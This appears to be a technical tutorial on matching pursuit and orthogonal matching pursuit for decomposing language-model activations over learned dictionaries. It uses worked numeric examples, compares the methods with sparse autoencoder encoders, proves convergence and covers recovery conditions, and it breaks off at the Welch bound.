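# Matching pursuit and orthogonal matching pursuit for decomposing neural network activations

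## What decomposing an activation means

Matching pursuit and orthogonal matching pursuit are algorithms for writing a vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large fixed collection. They choose the directions one at a time, each time taking the one that best fits the part of the vector that earlier choices left unexplained. Both algorithms come from signal processing in the early 1990s. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks, now apply them to activations, the numbers a network computes between its input and its output. They hope that each chosen direction stands for something a person can recognise, such as French text or program code.

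### Activations and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of d numbers for each token, called the activation and written as a vector x. Vision models produce the same kind of vector for patches of an image. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) decomposes the activations of a layer with 512 neurons, so d is 512 in that case.

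Reading an activation one neuron at a time mostly fails, because a single neuron can respond to many unrelated things. Bricken and colleagues describe one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such neurons are called polysemantic. One explanation for them is superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated in very small networks. A feature is a property that the network itself represents, and a network can represent more features than it has dimensions if each feature has its own direction in activation space rather than its own neuron. In a space with d dimensions, at most d directions can all be at right angles to each other. If there are more features than that, some directions overlap, and a measurement along one direction also picks up part of the features that overlap with it. This interference is tolerable as long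 as features are sparse, meaning that most of them are absent from most inputs.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) gives an example small enough to check by hand. Two features, each 0 or 1 and each present with probability p, are stored in a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. If we read a positive h as the first feature, a negative h as the second, and zero as neither, we are wrong only when both are present, which happens with probability p². When p is 0.05, this readout accounts for about 95% of each feature's variance. The best linear readout accounts for half, however rare the features are. A low score for a linear readout therefore does not show that a feature is missing.

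The same holds at scale. A single linear map that recovers every combination of k active features needs a number of dimensions that grows almost as k². Sparse optimisation, which works out which features are active separately for each input, can need only a number proportional to k, up to a logarithmic factor, if the directions are suitably arranged. This is the theoretical reason to use something like a pursuit algorithm. But no method can distinguish two combinations of features that give the same activation. For example, three directions in a plane at 120° to each other sum to zero, so an input with all three features equally active gives the same activation as an input with none.

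How closely real networks resemble these models is less settled. *Toy Models of Superposition* calls it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Polysemantic neurons are not proof of a resemblance, because rotating two perpendicular feature directions 45° away from the neuron axes makes both neurons respond to both features, even though the directions are still perpendicular. Some features are also not single directions. Shi and colleagues review experiments in which a language model's representations of days, months and years lie on circles. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) acknowledges this but adds that sparse coding can still find local structure in such shapes. In practice, it takes several single directions to cover a circle, each representing one stretch of it, so a reader who expects one direction per concept will be misled.

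### The sparse approximation problem

If the superposition picture is roughly right, an activation is a sum:

x = b + z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₙaₙ + e

Here b is a constant offset, the vectors a₁ to aₙ are directions of length 1, called atoms, the numbers z₁ to zₙ are their coefficients, and e is the remaining error. The atoms form the columns of a matrix D, the dictionary, so the equation shortens to x = b + Dz + e. The vector z is called the sparse code because nearly all its entries are zero, and the atoms with non-zero entries are its support. Dictionaries usually have many more atoms than the activation has dimensions. Bricken and colleagues used up to 131,072 atoms for 512-dimensional activations. They also point out that this decomposition is standard in dictionary learning and not specific to neural networks.

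Take D as given for now. The activation supplies d numbers and the code has n unknowns, far more than d, so in general infinitely many codes reproduce x exactly. Nearly all of them use hundreds of atoms and are useless to a reader. The problem worth solving, with b already subtracted from x, is:

minimise ‖x − Dz‖² subject to ‖z‖₀ ≤ k

The first expression is the squared error, summed over the entries of the activation. The second caps the number of non-zero coefficients at k. Natarajan (1995), in *Sparse approximate solutions to linear systems*, considered the reverse problem of finding the fewest non-zero coefficients that keep the error within a fixed tolerance.

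Given the support, ordinary least squares finds the best coefficients. If the atoms were all perpendicular, choosing the support would be easy too, because we could compute the inner product of x with every atom and keep the k largest in absolute value. But when atoms overlap, a large inner product may mean that the atom belongs in the sum, or only that it lies close to other atoms that do.

The brute-force method is to try every support. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) uses a dictionary size of 32,768 atoms in its comparisons. With a dictionary of that size and k = 5, which is small by the standards of the field, there are about 3.1 × 10²⁰ supports. A computer that fitted a billion of them every second would need about 10,000 years to decompose the activation for one token.

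Jokar and Pfetsch (2007), in *Exact and Approximate Sparse Solutions of Underdetermined Linear Equations*, computed exact optima for small instances with branch-and-cut, a cleverer search that rules out many supports at once. But the general problem is NP-hard, so no algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time unless P = NP. Davis, Mallat and Zhang (1994), in *Adaptive time-frequency decompositions*, gave this as the reason for settling for a greedy method. The standard proofs are Natarajan's and that of Davis, Mallat and Avellaneda (1997), in *Adaptive greedy approximations*. Nguyen, Soussen and colleagues, in *NP-hardness of ℓ0 minimization problems*, extended the result to nonnegative coefficients. This case is the most relevant here because the usual tools for activations produce only nonnegative coefficients.

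NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so a fast method could still find the right support every time for some dictionaries. Whether a dictionary learned from a real network is one of them is a separate question. A greedy method needs only about k passes through the dictionary instead of 10²⁰ trial fits, but it isn't generally guaranteed to find the best answer.

### Learning a dictionary and finding a code

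So far D has been given, but nobody knows a trained network's feature directions in advance, so the dictionary has to be learned. This is done once, by choosing atoms that work well across a huge sample of activations. Finding a code then means choosing coefficients for a single activation using the existing dictionary, and it is repeated for every token. Bricken and colleagues call this the "inner problem" of dictionary learning. Matching pursuit and orthogonal matching pursuit solve only the inner problem. They can run inside a procedure that learns the dictionary, but they don't change the atoms themselves, so with a bad dictionary they can approximate an activation accurately using meaningless atoms.

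A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, handles both jobs with one small network. Its encoder computes the code and its decoder rebuilds the activation:

z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

E is a matrix with one row per atom, c holds one adjustable offset per atom, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The columns of D are the atoms, which SAE papers usually call latents. Training adjusts E, D, b and c together to minimise ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients and λ sets its weight. Training uses this sum instead of the number of non-zero coefficients because that number has zero gradient almost everywhere, so gradient-based methods can't minimise it directly. The sum also penalises the size of the coefficients, which biases them all towards zero.

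Gao and colleagues removed the penalty by changing the encoder:

z = TopK(E(x − b))

TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the others to zero, so the researcher directly chooses the number of atoms used. "Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" reports an SAE of this design with 16 million latents, trained on activations from GPT-4.

Either encoder finds the code in a single pass, with one matrix multiplication and a cut-off. With ReLU, whether an atom is active depends on its own row of E and its own offset, not on the other atoms. With TopK, it also depends on the other atoms, but only through the size of their scores. A pursuit algorithm subtracts what one atom has explained before it scores the next, and neither encoder does this. The resulting extra error is the amortisation gap. A researcher can discard E and run a pursuit with the decoder's dictionary D instead, since D works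 without the encoder.

### Measuring a decomposition

L0 is the number of atoms in the code for one activation, or the average of that number over many activations. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager et al., 2025), a benchmark of more than 200 SAEs, gives 20 to 200 as the typical range because earlier work found the most interpretable latents there. Error almost always falls as L0 rises, so an error figure means little without its L0.

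Normalised error compares the squared error with that of a trivial guess, the mean activation x̄:

normalised error = (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

Explained variance is 1 minus the normalised error when both use the same baseline, so a normalised error of 0.2 is an explained variance of 80%. Dividing by the average of ‖x‖² instead of the variance makes the error look smaller whenever the activations have a nonzero mean, and much smaller when that mean is large.

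Squared error treats a direction as important if activations vary a lot along it, even though the direction may have little effect on the network's output. Shi and colleagues report a case in which an ordinary SAE used 593 latents on a cluster around one high-variance direction, while an SAE also trained to preserve the model's output used two. Scrambling that direction after the first token barely changed the model's predictions.

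Loss recovered gets closer to what the network uses. The researcher runs the model on ordinary text, replaces x with x̂ at the chosen layer, lets the remaining layers run, and records the cross-entropy loss, which is the model's average penalty for poor next-token predictions. The score, as *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) defines it, is:

loss recovered = 1 − (loss with x̂ − original loss) / (loss with zeros − original loss)

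A perfect reconstruction scores 100%, and one that is all zeros scores 0%. Replacing a layer's activations with zeros can damage a model so badly that almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison. The 16-million-latent SAE of Gao and colleagues scored 98.2%, but GPT-4 with that reconstruction inserted predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's pretraining compute. Some researchers use the mean activation instead of zeros, which sets a harder baseline, and scores from the two versions are not comparable.

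We can't tell from these numbers whether the atoms are the network's features. Gao and colleagues give the extreme example of a dictionary with infinitely many atoms, spread densely through the space, which reconstructs everything perfectly with L0 = 1 and reveals nothing. Matching pursuit can have a milder version of this problem. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) tested five types of SAE on artificial activations built from known directions. The SAEs that used matching pursuit as their encoder had the best explained variance but did poorly at recovering the true features. According to Shi and colleagues, those encoders use the overlaps between the true directions to lower the error without finding the directions themselves. This is a particular concern for pursuit algorithms because their strength is achieving low error at a given L0.

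### Where the algorithms came from

Mallat and Zhang (1993), in *Matching pursuits with time-frequency dictionaries*, introduced matching pursuit to break signals into waveforms, called atoms, from a redundant dictionary, which has more atoms than it needs. Their example was a dictionary of Gabor functions, which are short bursts of oscillation that fade in and out smoothly. Pati, Rezaiifar and Krishnaprasad (1993), working from a 1992 preprint of that paper, introduced a modification in *Orthogonal Matching Pursuit*. They noted that after any finite number of steps, matching pursuit generally does not give the best approximation possible with the atoms it has picked. Orthogonal matching pursuit does, because it refits all the coefficients after each pick.

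In a test with a dictionary of 351 wavelets, which algorithm needed less computation depended on the signal. For one signal, orthogonal matching pursuit took far fewer steps than plain matching pursuit but needed three to eight times as much computation to reach a given error. For another, which was an exact combination of three atoms, the orthogonal version finished in three steps, and plain matching pursuit needed about 20 times as much computation. The second signal resembles what interpretability researchers hope to find in an activation.

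Bricken and colleagues tried several classic dictionary-learning methods, a family that includes greedy search, before they settled on a sparse autoencoder (SAE). They wanted a method that could scale to 8 billion activations. They also worried that iterative methods might be "too strong". A network cannot run a long search between layers, so a solver that does might recover features the network cannot use. An SAE's encoder, by contrast, is built much like the network's own layers. The worry is reasonable but theoretical, and Shi and colleagues note that *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* took up the same argument in 2024 and left it untested.

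Researchers returned to pursuit methods anyway. The 2026 benchmark included matching-pursuit SAEs, and Shi and colleagues describe a report from the same year that used gradient pursuit to decompose a language model's activations without training an autoencoder. Gradient pursuit is a variant of orthogonal matching pursuit whose refit takes less compute.

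## How to run matching pursuit and orthogonal matching pursuit

At each step, matching pursuit (MP) and orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP) both pick the atom whose inner product with the residual r, the part of the activation still unexplained, is largest in absolute value. They then set the coefficients differently.

### Preparing the activation and the dictionary

If an SAE's decoder adds a bias b separately from the atoms, pursuit should start from x − b, whatever the encoder does. This is easy to get wrong because SAE encoders treat b differently. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, subtract it before encoding. The SAEs in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) and *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) feed the raw activation x to the encoder and use b only in the decoder. If someone replaces such an encoder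 with a pursuit but doesn't subtract b, the pursuit will waste picks on rebuilding b.

The same goes for any rescaling. In an experiment on a small language model, *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) standardised the activations with a mean and standard deviation computed over many of them, then rescaled them so that their typical length was the square root of their dimension. A dictionary learned from these activations suits only activations prepared in the same way, and anyone inserting the reconstruction into the model has to reverse both steps first.

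The other preparation concerns the length of the atoms. Suppose we add c times some vector v to the approximation. The squared error becomes:

‖r − cv‖² = ‖r‖² − 2c⟨r, v⟩ + c²‖v‖²

Here ⟨r, v⟩ is the inner product. The error is smallest when c = ⟨r, v⟩ / ‖v‖², which reduces it by ⟨r, v⟩² / ‖v‖². If each atom v has length 1, the best coefficient is the inner product itself. The selection rule picks the atom with the largest inner product in absolute value because that atom reduces the error most.

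If an atom's length is not 1, its inner product with the residual must be divided by that length when comparing atoms, and by the squared length when setting the coefficient. Skipping the first correction selects long atoms too often, and skipping the second can make a step increase the error. It is simpler to divide every atom by its length before starting. Dividing each final coefficient by its atom's original length then gives the coefficients for the original atoms, if they are needed. Costa and colleagues normalise their atoms, as do Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) in *Beyond SAEs*, so dictionaries from SAEs like theirs need no rescaling, which one line of code can confirm.

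### Matching pursuit step by step

With unit-length atoms a₁ to aₙ, MP runs as follows:

1. Set r = x − b and set every coefficient zⱼ to zero.
2. Compute the inner product ⟨r, aⱼ⟩ for every atom.
3. Pick the atom with the largest |⟨r, aⱼ⟩|, and let c = ⟨r, aⱼ⟩, keeping its sign. Break ties arbitrarily.
4. Add c to zⱼ.
5. Subtract caⱼ from r.
6. Go back to step 2, unless the residual is small enough or the number of steps has reached its limit.

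The reconstruction is x̂ = Dz + b. Pati and colleagues let step 3 pick any atom whose inner product is at least a fixed fraction of the largest, which allows a faster, approximate search. Tropp (2004) notes in *Greed is Good* that statisticians developed MP as projection pursuit regression, and that approximation theorists call it the pure greedy algorithm.

A dictionary of four atoms in three dimensions is enough to show how it behaves:

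d₁ = (1, 0, 0)

d₂ = (0.6, 0.8, 0)

d₃ = (0, 0, 1)

d₄ = (0, 0.6, 0.8)

All four have length 1, and d₁ and d₂ overlap, with an inner product of 0.6. Subtracting the bias from an example activation leaves 2d₁ + d₂ = (2.6, 0.8, 0). A good algorithm should return the coefficients 2 and 1 for d₁ and d₂.

The activation's inner products with the four atoms are 2.6, 2.2, 0 and 0.48, so MP picks d₁ and gives it a coefficient of 2.6. This is 0.6 too much, because it includes the part of d₂ that points along d₁. The residual is (0, 0.8, 0), and its inner products with the atoms are 0, 0.64, 0 and 0.48. MP picks d₂ with a coefficient of 0.64, which is too little. The residual is now (−0.384, 0.288, 0), and its largest inner product in absolute value is −0.384, with d₁. MP therefore picks d₁ again and lowers its coefficient to 2.216.

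Matching pursuit continues forever, correcting the coefficients of d₁ and d₂ in turn. The table shows the residual energy (the squared length of the residual) at each step, with OMP's results for comparison.

| Step | MP's pick and the amount added | MP's code so far | MP's residual energy | OMP's code so far | OMP's residual energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | empty | 7.4 | empty | 7.4 |
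| 1 | d₁, 2.6 | 2.6d₁ | 0.64 | 2.6d₁ | 0.64 |
| 2 | d₂, 0.64 | 2.6d₁ + 0.64d₂ | 0.2304 | 2d₁ + d₂ | 0 |
| 3 | d₁, −0.384 | 2.216d₁ + 0.64d₂ | 0.0829 | finished | |
| 4 | d₂, 0.2304 | 2.216d₁ + 0.8704d₂ | 0.0299 | | |
| 5 | d₁, −0.1382 | 2.0778d₁ + 0.8704d₂ | 0.0107 | | |

From step 2 onwards, each MP step multiplies the residual's energy by 0.36, the square of the overlap between d₁ and d₂. The coefficients approach 2 and 1 but never reach them, and it takes 15 steps for both to come within 0.001. After five steps the code still contains only two atoms, so anyone comparing MP with another method at equal L0 should count the non-zero coefficients rather than the steps.

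The same dictionary shows what goes wrong without the preparation. Suppose the SAE has a decoder bias of (0, 0, 5) and MP runs without subtracting it. The raw activation is (2.6, 0.8, 5), so MP first picks d₃ with a coefficient of 5, although d₃ has no part in the sum. Or suppose the bias is handled correctly but d₄ has length 2, making it (0, 1.2, 1.6). At step 2 its inner product with the residual is 0.96, which is larger than d₂'s 0.64, so MP picks the wrong atom. If MP then uses 0.96 as the coefficient without dividing by the squared length, the residual energy rises from 0.64 to 2.48.

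Step 3 of the example is a good test of an implementation because it is the first time MP returns to an atom it has already used. The pseudocode in Google DeepMind's *[Full Post] Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* fails this test. It stores the absolute value of the inner product as the coefficient, which moves the residual in the wrong direction along d₁ and raises the energy from 0.2304 to 0.6728. It also overwrites the atom's old coefficient instead of adding to it, so 2.6 becomes 0.384. These errors did not affect the team's own results, which came from gradient pursuit, but the post offers the pseudocode as a guide for people writing their own implementation.

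### Why matching pursuit converges

Three facts about MP follow from the update in step 5. Here r is the residual before a step, r′ is the residual after it, a is the atom picked and c is ⟨r, a⟩.

After each step, the residual is orthogonal to the atom just picked. Taking the inner product of r′ = r − ca with a gives:

⟨r′, a⟩ = ⟨r, a⟩ − c⟨a, a⟩ = c − c = 0

Because the chosen atom a has length 1, subtracting its contribution leaves a residual orthogonal to a. MP therefore never picks the same atom twice in a row unless the residual is already orthogonal to every atom.

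The energy splits exactly. Since r = r′ + ca and the two parts are at right angles, Pythagoras' theorem gives:

‖r‖² = ‖r′‖² + c²

At the first step of the example, the energy of 7.4 splits into 2.6² = 6.76 from the amount added and 0.64 left in the residual. Over all the steps, the energy of x − b equals the sum of the squared amounts added plus the energy still in the residual. A running total is therefore an easy check on the implementation, and the residual energy should never rise. The sum uses the amounts added at each step, not the final coefficients. The true code in the example has coefficients 2 and 1, whose squares add up to 5, but the activation's energy is 7.4. The other 2.4 comes from the overlap between d₁ and d₂ and can't be assigned to either atom alone. Squared coefficients are therefore a poor measure of how much each atom contributes when the atoms overlap.

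Finally, the residual shrinks to zero if the atoms span the whole space. Céline Aubel's lecture notes on orthogonal matching pursuit give a short proof. Let m(r) be the largest |⟨r, aⱼ⟩| divided by ‖r‖, which is the absolute cosine of the angle between the residual and the best atom. The energy split then becomes:

‖r′‖² = (1 − m(r)²)‖r‖²

If the atoms span the space, no non-zero vector is orthogonal to all of them, so m(r) is positive for every possible residual. It depends only on the direction of r and changes continuously with it. The set of all directions is the unit sphere, which is closed and bounded, so m has a smallest value m₀ there, and m₀ is also positive. Each step therefore removes at least a fraction m₀² of the remaining energy. After t steps, the energy is at most:

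(1 − m₀²)ᵗ ‖x − b‖²

This goes to zero as t grows. If the atoms don't span the space, the part of x − b outside their span stays in the residual, and the rest shrinks in the same way. The rate depends on the dictionary, and m₀ can be small for a large activation space.

The proof needs the absolute value in step 3. Costa and colleagues state the same convergence result for their autoencoder, whose encoder is matching pursuit, but their printed algorithm picks the largest signed inner product. On the four-atom example, that version skips the −0.384 at step 3 and picks d₄ with 0.1728. No atom then has a positive inner product with the residual, so the algorithm stalls with an energy of 0.2005 and an atom in the code that doesn't belong there. SAE codes are usually non-negative, and dropping the absolute value is the obvious way to keep them so. But doing this forbids negative steps, which is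 stricter than forbidding negative coefficients and removes MP's only way to correct an overshoot. In the example, the negative step would have lowered d₁'s coefficient from 2.6 to 2.216, which is still positive.

Convergence also guarantees only that the reconstruction approaches the activation. The code may still differ from the one that generated the activation.

### Orthogonal matching pursuit step by step

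OMP keeps a list S of the atoms it has picked:

1. Set r = x − b and start with S empty.
2. Compute ⟨r, aⱼ⟩ for every atom.
3. Pick the atom with the largest |⟨r, aⱼ⟩| and add it to S. If the largest value is zero, or too small to distinguish from rounding error, stop instead.
4. Find the coefficients for all the atoms in S that minimise the squared error, using ordinary least squares.
5. Set r to x − b minus the weighted sum of the atoms in S, with the new coefficients.
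6. Go back to step 2, unless the residual is small enough or S has reached its maximum size.

If D_S is the matrix whose columns are the atoms in S and z_S is the list of their coefficients, step 4 amounts to solving:

(D_SᵀD_S) z_S = D_Sᵀ(x − b)

This is a small system, with one equation for each atom chosen so far. The entries of D_SᵀD_S are the inner products between the chosen atoms, so the solution accounts for their overlap.

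On the example, OMP's first step is the same as MP's, because with a single atom there is nothing to refit. It then picks d₂, also like MP, and solves:

z₁ + 0.6z₂ = 2.6

0.6z₁ + z₂ = 2.2

The solution is z₁ = 2 and z₂ = 1. The residual is zero, so OMP stops after two picks with the exact code.

Pati and colleagues derived a way to update the coefficients without solving the whole system again, and it shows why MP's coefficient of 0.64 for d₂ is wrong. The update splits the new atom into a combination of the earlier atoms and a part orthogonal to them. For d₂ these are 0.6d₁ and (0, 0.8, 0). The orthogonal part doesn't have length 1, so OMP divides the projection by that part's squared length, which gives d₂ a coefficient of 0.64 / 0.64 = 1. Adding one unit of d₂ also adds 0.6d₁, so OMP lowers the coefficient of d₁ from 2.6 to 2. MP makes neither adjustment, so its coefficients stay at 2.6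 and 0.64.

After each refit, the residual is orthogonal to every atom in S, which gives OMP its name. If the residual still had a non-zero inner product with one of these atoms, a small change in that atom's coefficient would lower the error, so the coefficients would not be the least-squares solution.

OMP never picks the same atom twice. Atoms already in S have an inner product of zero with the residual, so OMP picks an atom with a non-zero inner product instead. The number of picks therefore equals the number of atoms used, unless a refit sets a coefficient to exactly zero, which is unlikely.

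As Tropp points out, OMP also reaches a residual of zero after at most d picks in a d-dimensional space, provided that the dictionary spans the space. A new atom can't be a combination of the atoms in S, because every such combination is orthogonal to the residual and the new atom isn't. Each pick therefore adds a dimension to the space that the chosen atoms span. This limit is of little practical use here, because researchers want a small residual after a few dozen picks, which this limit doesn't guarantee.

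For the same residual and new atom, OMP lowers the energy by at least as much as MP does. MP's reduction is ⟨r, a⟩², and OMP's is ⟨r, a⟩² divided by the squared length of the new part of the atom, which is at most 1. In the example, adding d₂ removes 0.4096 under MP and the full 0.64 under OMP. However, OMP ranks atoms by their inner products before the refit, not by how much the error would fall after it, so it doesn't always pick the atom that would reduce the error most, even for the next step. Neither algorithm removes an atom after picking it, so later picks can only reduce the effect of an early mistake.

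### How refitting changes later picks

Refitting after each pick improves the coefficients and can also change which atoms OMP picks later, because the next pick depends on the residual, which the refit changes. Running MP and refitting once at the end is therefore not equivalent to OMP.

Add a weak third component to the example, so that the activation is 2d₁ + d₂ + 0.1d₃ = (2.6, 0.8, 0.1). Both algorithms still pick d₁ and then d₂. Their residuals now differ, and so do the inner products that determine the third pick:

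| Algorithm | Residual after two picks | d₁ | d₂ | d₃ | d₄ | Third pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MP | (−0.384, 0.288, 0.1) | −0.384 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2528 | d₁ |
| OMP | (0, 0, 0.1) | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.08 | d₃ |

OMP picks d₃ with a coefficient of 0.1 and finishes with the exact code. In MP's residual, the weak component is buried under errors left over from d₁ and d₂. MP spends its third pick on d₁, and the fourth goes to d₄, which isn't in the sum at all but narrowly beats d₂ by 0.2528 to 0.2304. It picks d₂ fifth. When it gets to d₃, at the sixth step, it gives it a coefficient of −0.102, because d₄ has by then overshot in that direction. After that, it alternates between d₁ and d₂ forever. The residual goes to zero, as the proof says it must, while the code approaches:

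2.114d₁ + 0.810d₂ − 0.102d₃ + 0.253d₄

This reproduces the activation exactly in the limit, but it includes an atom that isn't part of the activation and gives another atom the wrong sign. In a real dictionary, where each atom has an interpretation, a reader would wrongly conclude that the concept behind d₄ was present.

Refitting at the end doesn't repair this. After four steps, MP has picked d₁, d₂ and d₄, and least squares on those three gives coefficients of 2.056, 0.906 and 0.125 with zero error. Any three independent atoms can reproduce any vector in three dimensions, so the zero error doesn't show that MP picked the right ones. Real activations have hundreds of dimensions or more, and a handful of wrong atoms will rarely fit them exactly, but the refit still can't add an atom that the search passed over. Choi and colleagues use this kind of refit in their method. They choose the atoms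 by minimising the squared error plus a penalty on the size of the coefficients, then refit without the penalty because it had made the coefficients too small. As they say, this adjusts only the magnitudes and activates no new atoms. That is all they need from the refit, but OMP instead refits before every new choice.

The size of the effect depends on how far MP's residual drifts back towards atoms it has already used. Google DeepMind prefers OMP because MP keeps the residual orthogonal to the latest atom but not to the earlier ones. In the example the drift is severe, with a cosine of −0.8 between the residual and d₁ after step 2. *From Flat to Hierarchical* reports much milder drift for dictionaries trained with MP as the encoder, where the residual was often nearly orthogonal to all the atoms picked before. A refit should change little for such a dictionary. But those dictionaries had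 adapted to MP during training, so this result is weak grounds for skipping the refit when the dictionary comes from an ordinary SAE.

The refit in orthogonal matching pursuit adds computation at every step. Gradient pursuit, which *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* used, reduces this by approximating the refit.

### What a one-pass encoder does with the same activation

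A TopK encoder keeps the k largest scores. If its rows are the atoms themselves, its scores are the inner products that MP computes at its first step. For 2d₁ + d₂ they are 2.6, 2.2, 0 and 0.48. With k = 2, the encoder correctly picks d₁ and d₂, but their coefficients, 2.6 and 2.2, are too large because they count the part that the two atoms share twice. The reconstruction is (3.92, 1.76, 0) and the error energy is 2.664, compared with 0.2304 for MP after two steps. With d₁ alone the error energy is 0.64, so adding d₂ makes the reconstruction worse even though d₂ is a correct atom.

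The encoder can also pick the wrong atoms. For example, the activation 2d₁ + 0.5d₄ = (2, 0.3, 0.4) has scores 2, 1.44, 0.4 and 0.5, so the encoder keeps d₁ and d₂. The activation doesn't contain d₂, but d₂ scores high because it overlaps with d₁, which has a large coefficient. MP also picks d₁ first, but it then subtracts 2d₁ and scores the atoms against the residual, (0, 0.3, 0.4). The score of d₂ falls from 1.44 to 0.24, while d₄ still scores 0.5, so MP picks d₄. MP gets the exact code in two steps, and so does OMP, because d₁ and d₄ are perpendicular. *From Flat to Hierarchical* explains that each step is a linear projection of the residual, but the residual depends on the earlier picks, so the code as a whole isn't a linear function of the activation.

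Using the atoms as the encoder's rows is a little unfair, since a trained encoder learns its own rows. The rows (1, −0.75, 0) for d₁ and (0, 1.25, 0) for d₂ would return exactly 2 and 1 for the first activation. But the second row would also give d₂ a score of 0.75 when the activation was d₄ alone. No set of rows can give the right scores for every combination of the four atoms, because a linear map can't recover four independent coefficients from three numbers. The cut-off can remove small false scores, and training will favour the most common combinations, but some error remains for the others. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes this as trading precision for speed.

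Choi and colleagues measured how much accuracy is lost by using an SAE's encoder instead of solving for the codes. They built artificial 768-dimensional activations from known atoms, with about 60 active at a time, and trained TopK SAEs on them. They then kept the decoders and solved for the codes again, one activation at a time. Their solver was FISTA, an iterative method for the penalised problem rather than a pursuit algorithm, so the results show what the encoder misses but not how well MP or OMP would do. With 3,072 atoms, the SAE learned the dictionary almost perfectly, and solving again raised the explained variance from 81% to 92% at the same L0 of 60. The average correlation with the true coefficients rose from 0.86 to 0.95. With 12,288 atoms, the SAE failed to learn the dictionary, and solving again raised the explained variance only from 40% to 42%, while the correlation with the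 true coefficients stayed at 0.02.

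## How to tell whether greedy selection will find the right atoms

Pursuit avoided the one-pass encoder's mistakes in the examples so far, but it can also choose wrong atoms. It compares the residual with one atom at a time, so an atom that resembles the sum of several true atoms can score higher than any of them. Whether this happens depends on how much the atoms overlap, how many are active and how their coefficients compare in size. Several theorems guarantee that it won't happen under certain conditions, but the strictest of them only apply when fewer atoms are active than in many SAEs.

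### A distractor that beats the true atoms

Take a dictionary of three atoms, all of length 1:

a = (1, 0, 0)

b = (0, 1, 0)

c = (2/3, 2/3, 1/3)

Suppose the activation is a + b = (1, 1, 0) once the bias is gone. Its inner product with a is 1, with b also 1, and with c 4/3. Both algorithms therefore pick c first, although c isn't in the sum. OMP then continues as follows, if it breaks the tie between a and b in favour of a:

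| Pick | OMP's code | Residual energy |
|---|---|---|
| c | 1.333c | 0.222 |
| a | 1.2c + 0.2a | 0.2 |
| b | 0c + a + b | 0 |

The third refit gives c a coefficient of exactly zero, so OMP finds the right code, but it needs three picks where two atoms suffice. With a limit of two picks, it would have returned 1.2c + 0.2a. MP also approaches the right code, but slowly. The coefficient of c is multiplied by 8/9 every three steps and takes 127 steps to fall below 0.01.

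The failure depends on the coefficients. For 3a + b, the inner products with a, b and c are 3, 1 and 8/3, so both algorithms pick a, then b, and finish. For a − b, the inner product with c is zero, so neither algorithm picks it. The algorithms pick the distractor c first only when the coefficients of a and b have the same sign and neither is more than twice the size of the other.

### The exact recovery condition

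Tropp found a condition that rules out distractors for a given support S. As before, D_S is the matrix of atoms in S. For an atom ψ outside S, find the least-squares coefficients w that best approximate ψ using only the atoms in S, and add up their absolute values. The exact recovery condition is that this sum is below 1 for every outside atom:

‖w‖₁ < 1, where w = (D_SᵀD_S)⁻¹D_Sᵀψ

In the example, the best approximation to c from a and b is (2/3)a + (2/3)b. The sum is 4/3, so the condition fails.

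The proof is short. As long as OMP has picked only true atoms, its residual r is a combination of true atoms. The part of ψ that is orthogonal to all of them then contributes nothing to its inner product with r, which leaves:

|⟨ψ, r⟩| = |Σ wᵢ⟨aᵢ, r⟩| ≤ ‖w‖₁ · max |⟨aᵢ, r⟩|

If ‖w‖₁ is below 1, then ψ scores less than the best true atom, so the next pick is also a true atom. OMP never repeats an atom, so it finds all k true atoms in k picks. MP also picks only true atoms, but it can pick the same ones many times. If the search accepts any atom whose score is at least some fraction of the best score, ‖w‖₁ has to be below that fraction instead of 1.

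The theorem assumes that the activation is an exact combination of linearly independent atoms and that no smaller set of atoms could produce it. Because it makes no assumption about the coefficients, the guarantee is general but the condition is strict. Tropp also proved a partial converse. If every code with k atoms is unique and the condition fails for S, then some combination of the atoms in S makes OMP pick a wrong atom first. OMP may still recover other combinations of the same atoms. In the four-atom dictionary of the previous section, the outside atom d₄ has a sum of 1.2 for the support d₁ and d₂, so the condition fails, but OMP still decomposed 2d₁ + d₂ correctly. It fails on 2.5d₂ − 2.5d₁, where d₄ scores 1.2 and the true atoms score only 1. It succeeds on every combination of d₁ and d₂ with positive coefficients, which are the only kind an SAE produces.

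### Coherence and the Babel function

Nobody knows the support in advance, and checking the condition for every possible support would be as slow as brute force. Coherence, the largest absolute inner product between two different atoms, gives a cruder test that needs to run only once per dictionary. If μ is the coherence, both algorithms recover every combination of k atoms, whatever the coefficients, as long as:

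k < (1 + 1/μ)/2

The weakness of this test is that a single pair of similar atoms determines μ. Tropp therefore also used the cumulative coherence, which usually goes by the name of the Babel function. Its value μ₁(m) is the largest total of absolute inner products between one atom and any m others. The exact recovery condition holds for every support of size k if:

μ₁(k − 1) + μ₁(k) < 1

The first term limits how much the k true atoms overlap with each other, and the second limits how much an outside atom can overlap with them. Since μ₁(m) is at most mμ, the coherence bound follows.

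The two tests can differ greatly in how many atoms they cover. Tropp gives the example of a dictionary of decaying pulses, each starting one time step after the last. The inner product of two pulses is 0.2 raised to the power of the delay between them. The coherence is 0.2, so the first test covers only two atoms. But the inner products shrink so fast as the delay grows that the Babel function never reaches 0.5, so the second test covers any finite number.

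For activations, neither test can do much, because so many atoms don't fit into the space without overlapping. The Welch bound gives the lowest coherence that n atoms in d dimensions can possibly have:

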